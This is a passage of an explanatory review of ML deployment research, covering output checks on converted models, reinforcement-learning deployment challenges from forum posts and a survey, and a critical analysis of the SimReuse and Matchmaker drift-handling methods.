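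Converters keep changing. PyTorch replaced its default ONNX exporter in version 2.9, so the faults in older reports may be gone and new ones may have appeared. AI agents now do some of the conversion work. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an agent repaired a faulty graph by renaming duplicate outputs and re-sorting the operations, although its instructions did not cover that error. *AIPC* (2026) reports that most agents eventually find a valid repair, but that some saved patched files along the way and then could not trace later failures.

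No matter who converts the model, someone should compare its outputs with the original's on the same inputs. Rane's method uses only 200 training inputs, those on which the original's scores for its top two labels are closest, and raises an alarm if the converted model labels any of them differently. It caught all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels and raised no false alarms on the 35 full-precision versions that changed none. It is a better test than accuracy, though Rane tried it on only five models.

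### Deploying agents that learn by trial and error

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) adds a complication, because an agent's action affects what it observes next. If quantisation changes 4% of an agent's actions, independently at each step, the chance of at least one changed action over 100 steps is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. Many of these may be harmless, but even one can lead the agent into a situation that the original agent would have avoided.

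In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023), Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues in Khomh's group looked for the problems that developers meet in practice. They collected 357 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow: 152 about servers and the cloud, 91 about game engines, 69 about mobile and embedded devices, and 45 about browsers. Two researchers built a first taxonomy from 40% of the posts, then each labelled the rest separately. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.784), but this figure excludes posts that did not fit the first taxonomy, which were probably among the hardest to label.

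The team found 31 challenges in 11 categories. To validate these challenges, it emailed 218 people, and 21 of them answered a survey. The table gives the survey results as numbers of people, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Category | Share of posts | Respondents who had met it | Of those, rated it highly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment infrastructure | 21.3% | 10 | 2 |
| General questions | 20.2% | not asked | not asked |
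| Reinforcement learning environment | 14.0% | 17 | 11 |
| Data processing | 11.8% | 16 | 3 |
| Loading and saving the agent | 11.1% | 15 | 3 |
| Performance | 6.2% | 14 | 6 |
| Communication | 5.9% | 5 | 1 |
| Displaying the environment | 5.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Exporting the agent | 2.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Continuous learning | 0.8% | 4 | 2 |
| Handling requests | 0.6% | 5 | 0 |

Many infrastructure problems involve software versions. One developer got an error because TensorFlow 1.7.0 was incompatible with the installed version of ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in the Unity game engine.

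In a data-processing case, a developer trained a model with the same toolkit, ML-Agents, tried to run it in TensorFlow and got an error about the shape of the input. A network that expects a table with one row of eight numbers may reject a plain list of eight numbers, even if every value is correct.

Communication problems arise because the agent and its environment are often separate programs. One developer had a game in C++ and a learning algorithm in Python, and asked how to make them communicate properly. At every step the game has to send its current state, wait for an action and carry it out. If the connection is slow, the agent may react to a state that has already passed.

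Software can also run slower on hardware that should be faster. One developer ran many simulated environments in parallel on Google's cloud and found that the simulation was twice as fast on the development machine. Another tested Google's Coral, a device for running neural networks, and found it much slower than an ordinary processor.

### Whether deployment questions are harder

Haj Yahmed and colleagues conclude that deployment is harder than other parts of DRL development. They compared the 357 deployment posts with a random sample of 339 DRL posts on other subjects. The median time to an accepted answer was 22.58 hours for deployment questions (20.6 in the paper's difficulty table) and 8.83 hours for the others. No answer was accepted for 74% of the deployment questions and 68% of the others.

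The gap in unanswered questions could be chance. The pooled share is 71.1%, so

z = (0.74 − 0.68) / √(0.711 × 0.289 × (1/357 + 1/339)) ≈ 1.75

The usual 5% threshold is 1.96. If the two kinds of question were equally likely to go unanswered, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time.

The measure is also doubtful. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* that 70% of questions about deep reinforcement learning had no accepted answer, sometimes because the person who asked had forgotten to mark one.

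The difference in waiting time is larger and more convincing, although the paper gives no significance test for it. It also varies by platform. Browser questions had a median wait of 3.1 hours, shorter than for questions unrelated to deployment. A long wait may mean that a question is hard, or that few people who could answer it saw it.

The ranking of individual categories is much less certain. The paper calls communication the most difficult challenge common to all platforms, with a median wait of 98 hours. But only about 21 posts dealt with communication, and 81% of them had no accepted answer, so the median comes from about four answers.

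### The gap between training and production environments

Developers asked most about infrastructure, but survey respondents were more worried about the environment, meaning the real or simulated world in which the agent acts. Of the 21 respondents, 81% had run into environment problems, and 65% of those rated them highly severe. For infrastructure problems, the figures were 48% and 20%. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the difference is clear, with 11 people rating environment problems highly severe and two rating infrastructure problems that way.

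However, the forum and the survey may not have measured the same thing. Nearly half of the environment posts were about installing libraries such as Gym, a toolkit for building simulated environments. Haj Yahmed and colleagues interpret the survey answers more broadly, to include the gap between simulation and reality. One respondent named the mismatch between training and production environments as a challenge missing from the taxonomy. Forum posts may have missed this problem because a physical setting such as a factory floor is harder to share in a post than an error message.

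Suppose a warehouse robot learns to brake in a simulator where its camera responds instantly and the floor always has the same grip. In the real warehouse, the camera image arrives a tenth of a second late, so at two metres per second the robot travels another 20 centimetres before it can react. On a dusty floor, it slides further. Converting the trained agent perfectly would not help, because the original agent would also brake too late.

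## Maintaining a model as its data change

Some models work well at first but get worse as the data they receive become less like their training data. Engineers then have to decide when to replace the model, and with what.

### Forms of concept drift

In the broad sense, concept drift is any change over time in the data or relationships a model has learned. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Matchmaker*, Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) reserve it for changes in the relation between a model's inputs and the right answer, and call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. For the utility, a week of record cold is covariate shift, because the model has seen few such temperatures but households respond to cold as before. The spread of heat pumps is concept drift even in the narrow sense.

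The main study of maintenance from Khomh's group is by Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, who revised it in 2025. They distinguish four forms of drift:

- Sudden drift happens at one moment, as when a large factory closes and demand drops overnight.
- In gradual drift, the old and new patterns overlap for a while. Offices might try working from home on some days before they adopt it for good.
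- Incremental drift proceeds in small steps, like the spread of heat pumps.
- In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, for instance every August when residents go on holiday.

The right remedy depends on how the data change. After a lasting change, such as a factory closing, older data are misleading, but if the change is seasonal, data from last August may be the right data for the model this August.

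### When to retrain

The cheapest strategy is to train a model once and never update it, which works only while the data stay much the same.

Many organisations retrain on a schedule instead, using either the full history or only the most recent window of data. A full history includes every season, while a recent window contains less outdated data and takes less time to process. With either choice, the model can still lose accuracy between updates. Mallick and colleagues studied two models at Microsoft's cloud service, one that helps send network incidents to the right team and one that predicts how much a virtual machine will use its processor. Microsoft retrained the first every week and the second every day, yet accuracy sometimes dropped by as much as 40%.

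A third strategy is to retrain only after detecting drift. The detector that Majidi and colleagues used compares a model's error rates in its training period and the next period, using the same kind of z-test as for the unanswered forum questions above. If the model is wrong on 5% of 1,000 old cases and 8% of 1,000 new ones, z is about 2.7, which is above 1.96, so the engineers retrain. This avoids unnecessary updates, but the detector requires the right answers, so it can detect drift only after the model has made mistakes, and it would be nearly useless at the bank that waits years to learn about loan defaults.

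### How SimReuse chooses a model

None of the three strategies uses the old models. Majidi and colleagues' tool, SimReuse, keeps those models to reuse when a pattern returns. It works in five steps.

1. It looks for a repeating period in the quantity to be predicted, such as daily average demand. To do this it compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of days, the lag. If x(t) is the value on day t and m is the average, then

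   autocorrelation at a lag of k days = sum of (x(t) − m)(x(t + k) − m) / sum of (x(t) − m)²

A high autocorrelation at a lag of k days means that values k days apart tend to be high or low together. SimReuse picks the lag with the highest peak between 14 days and nine months, or a shorter lag if that range has no peak, and cuts the series into windows of that length. It then forecasts the values in the next window, either by exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight, or by assuming that the next window will look like the last one (the similarity assumption). It compares the distribution of the forecast values with the distributions in past windows. If the most recent window is the closest match, SimReuse trains a new model on that window. Otherwise it reuses the model from the window that matches best. If that window has no model of its own, because SimReuse used an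 older one at the time, it trains one on that window's data.

For step 4, Majidi and colleagues tried two measures. One is the total variation distance between distributions P and Q:

total variation = ½ × sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose the utility expects low demand in 50% of hours, medium in 30% and high in 20%. A window from April had shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so its distance from the forecast is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. If the last two weeks had shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their distance is 0.2, so SimReuse takes the April model.

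The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, also accounts for how far apart the values are. A window with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the forecast, the same as the April window. But turning the forecast into this window means moving 10% of the hours by one category, while turning it into the April window means moving them by two, so the Wasserstein distances are 0.1 and 0.2.

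The method has two weak points. Majidi and colleagues do not state a maximum distance for a match, so the best match may still be a poor one. SimReuse also compares only the values to be predicted. For example, demand in a mild winter with many heat pumps may have the same distribution as demand in a cold winter with few, but a model trained on the cold winter would have learned the wrong relation between temperature and demand for the mild one.

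### Matchmaker's choice for each input

Matchmaker, the earlier system by Mallick and colleagues, also keeps old models but chooses among them for every input. It ranks the models once by how many of their training examples resemble the new input, and again by how accurate they are on the latest data with known answers. It then adds up each model's points from the two rankings and chooses the model with the highest total. With three models, first place is worth two points and second place one. If a January model ranks first for resemblance and last for recent accuracy, it gets two points. A June model that ranks second for resemblance and first for accuracy gets three, so Matchmaker chooses the June model.

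Compared with Microsoft's existing retraining, Matchmaker improved accuracy by up to 14% on the network incidents and 2% on the virtual machines. It cut operating costs by 18% and 1%, respectively.

Matchmaker trains a model on every batch of data, so it doesn't reduce training. SimReuse picks one model for a whole window before the data arrive, which should reduce both training and computation at prediction time. Majidi and colleagues argue that Matchmaker's comparisons slow its predictions, although Mallick and colleagues compute most of the scores in advance. These studies include no experiment comparing the two systems. Matchmaker's one clear advantage is that it tests old models on recent data. SimReuse could add this check with little extra computing time, since running a model usually takes much less time than training one.

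### The test on five time series

Majidi and colleagues tested SimReuse on five public series with four learning algorithms. Two were the LSTM and GRU networks from the conversion experiment. The others were random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. With two forecasting options and two distance measures, this gives 16 settings per series.

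The table gives average results. "Windows with drift" is the share of windows in which the detector found drift, and the last three columns give computing time in seconds per year of data.

| Series | Window | Windows with drift | Retrainings SimReuse avoided | Scheduled | Drift-triggered | SimReuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, New South Wales | 14 days | 50% | 46% | 425 | 47 | 54 |
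| Electricity use, Zurich | 14 days | 76% | 36% | 631 | 109 | 76 |
| Oil temperature in a transformer | 7 days | 31% | 50% | 180 | 41 | 56 |
| Air temperature, Germany | 15 days | 69% | 42% | 1,026 | 135 | 95 |
| Indian stock index NIFTY-50 | 258 trading days | 36% | 39% | 205 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

From these results, Majidi and colleagues conclude that SimReuse costs about one eighth as much as scheduled retraining and about 88% as much as drift-triggered retraining, with errors comparable to both. The paper's first version, whose abstract Mila still lists, covered four series and reported a 15-fold gain over the best alternative. At a conference in April 2026, Majidi, Khomh, Li and Nikanjam (2026) presented the newer one-eighth figure as an 87.5% cut in maintenance costs.

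### Where the eightfold saving comes from

If SimReuse avoids half of the retrainings, it should cost about half as much. An eightfold saving needs another explanation.

This is because the time for scheduled retraining includes a search for the best window length. For most series, Majidi and colleagues tried seven lengths from 5 to 90 days, and each trial meant training models across the data. Suppose one such pass takes a minute, and SimReuse takes half a minute plus the time for its forecasts and comparisons. Scheduled retraining then takes eight minutes for the seven trials and the final pass, so SimReuse is at most 16 times faster. Without the search, it would be at most twice as fast. The effect is clearest for the stock index, where SimReuse avoided 39% of the retrainings but took less than 1/250 of the time.

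An organisation might repeat the search occasionally but wouldn't do so at every update, so the retraining counts are a better guide to routine maintenance. They suggest SimReuse would need roughly 50% to 64% as much computation as a schedule with the same windows, plus some overhead. That would still be a useful saving for a model that takes a lot of computation to train.

Drift-triggered retraining is a fairer comparison, but the average obscures differences between the datasets. SimReuse required less computation on the Zurich and air temperature series and more on the other three, because of how often each method retrains. On the Zurich series, the detector found drift in 76% of windows, while SimReuse trained a new model for about 64%. On the transformer series, the figures were 31% and 50%. An engineer could therefore run the drift detector on past data first, and consider SimReuse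 only if it detects drift very often.

### Whether reuse keeps errors low

The claim of comparable errors rests on a Mann-Whitney U test, which found no clear difference between SimReuse and either scheduled retraining (p = 0.945) or drift-triggered retraining (p = 0.574). To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to say how much extra error they would accept and then show that the difference is smaller.

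The test was also a poor choice for these data. It ranks the errors of both methods together and checks whether one method's errors tend to rank higher. Majidi and colleagues pooled the errors from all series, although some series are much harder to predict than others. If scheduled retraining had errors of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on five series, and reuse were 50% worse on each, the two methods would alternate in the ranking and the test would give p = 0.69. A paired test, which compares the methods within each series, would be much better at detecting such a consistent difference.

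The paper's detailed results give each method's mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and true values, on data scaled from 0 to 1. SimReuse had a larger error than scheduled retraining in 51 of the 80 settings, a smaller one in 28 and the same in one. Its error was smaller than that of drift-triggered retraining in 43 settings and larger in 34.

The next table counts the settings in which SimReuse had a smaller error than scheduled retraining.

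| Series | Wasserstein distance (of 8) | Total variation (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, New South Wales | 8 | 6 |
| Electricity use, Zurich | 2 | 1 |
| Oil temperature in a transformer | 8 | 0 |
| Air temperature, Germany | 2 | 0 |
| NIFTY-50 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 8 |

For the transformer, the choice of distance measure determined the result in every setting, although Majidi and colleagues write that it has no significant effect on the error. The worst setting combined a random forest with total variation and the similarity assumption. There, SimReuse had an error of 0.062, compared with 0.0055 for scheduled retraining and 0.014 for random guessing. The other three algorithms also did worse than random guessing with total variation and the similarity assumption, so the result was not due to one unlucky training run. Total variation may be the cause because it treats near and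 distant misses alike, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Even SimReuse's good results need some caution, because Majidi and colleagues report its errors only for windows in which it reused a model, and those windows differ between settings. With a random forest, however, the error of scheduled retraining is the same in all four settings for each series, so that error seems to cover a fixed set of windows. Some of SimReuse's advantage in New South Wales could therefore come from easier windows.

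### Seasons, holidays and large models

Majidi and colleagues acknowledge that their five series may not represent other fields. They reply that researchers use these series widely, and they call for tests elsewhere. They used two distance measures, two forecasting options and several algorithms so that no single method would determine the results. This was sensible, since the transformer problem would not be visible otherwise.

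They do not discuss one limitation, which is that the Zurich and air temperature series each cover only 2020. A model trained on one winter is therefore never reused in the next, though that is the most obvious use for the method. SimReuse can only match, say, a mild spring fortnight with one in autumn, which may be why it did poorly on both series.

Majidi and colleagues also left out a natural comparison, a model trained on the full history, which would have seen earlier seasons too. They trained their scheduled models only on recent data because a full history is hard to process at scale, but their runs take seconds or minutes, so they could have tested both.

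Majidi and colleagues warn that SimReuse may also fail to forecast web traffic on unusual days such as Black Friday, when shopping patterns change abruptly. They say that in the worst case, when no past window is similar, SimReuse trains a new model and performs as well as scheduled retraining. The transformer result contradicts this, because there SimReuse reused models that were worse than guessing. Setting a maximum distance for matches might prevent such reuse.

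At the cloud price Majidi and colleagues used, computing cost an average of only 1.6 cents a year for scheduled retraining and 0.2 cents for SimReuse. They left storage out of the comparison because developers can keep models on their own machines. They estimated that storing a year's worth of random forests for the air temperature series would cost at most 7.7 cents, about ten times the 0.8 cents that SimReuse saved in computing for that model.

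For large models, they calculate the savings rather than measure them in an experiment. Training for a week on a powerful cloud server would cost $822, so a company that skipped ten such runs a year would save $8,220, and storage would matter much less. They did not test whether an old model of that size would still predict well enough.

### Reports from practitioners

Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* and identified 18 recurring problems. They traced most of these to missing tools, organisational difficulties or limited knowledge, none of which cheaper retraining would fix.

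Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022, before language models became common in products. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), they reported that the engineers automated regular retraining to handle drift but received too many alerts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the researchers reported that some engineers switched to an older model when the current one failed.

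Teams that build agents on another company's language model usually can't retrain it. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults and attributed 28.0% to mismatched data formats and 21.9% to dependency drift, meaning changes in the software an agent relies on. In *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026) report that projects that run language models themselves mostly use a single serving framework, most visibly vLLM.

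Agents can now do some of the repairs. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, tested an agent on servers that connect language models to outside tools. It fixed 41 of 60 real bugs within three attempts, compared with 26 for a simpler agent using the same model. The agent had feedback from automatic checks, which a maintainer might have to write before using it on a new bug. Many of its failures involved configuration and packaging.
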